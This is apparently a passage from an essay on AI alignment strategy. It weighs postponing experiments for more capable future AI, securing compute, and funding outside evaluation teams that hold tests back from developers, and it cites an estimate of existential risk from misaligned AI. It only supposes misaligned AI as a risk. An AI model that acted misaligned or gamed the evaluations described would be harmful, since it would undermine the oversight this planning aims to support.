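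Some alignment experiments can reasonably wait, because next year's AI will probably run them better and more cheaply. But Carlsmith warns that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Collecting those examples takes time. So does securing computing power, and the Superalignment team's experience is a reason to get the chips before they are needed. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, there will be little time for the postponed work.

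Some projects are worth funding on every view. If better evaluation cut the risk by 2.75 points whichever view was right, it would be the best of the three choices for any probability between 25% and 58%. A benefit on either view seems plausible, because the sequential plan depends on judging an AI's alignment research and the parallel view requires tests for superhuman abilities and for groups of agents. Sarma and colleagues recommend evaluation teams outside the leading laboratories that keep creating new tests and hold some back from developers. Fixing security flaws also helps on every view because it protects against human attackers as well as AI.

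The total amount of safety effort may matter more than how it is divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He estimates that international coordination and a large investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.
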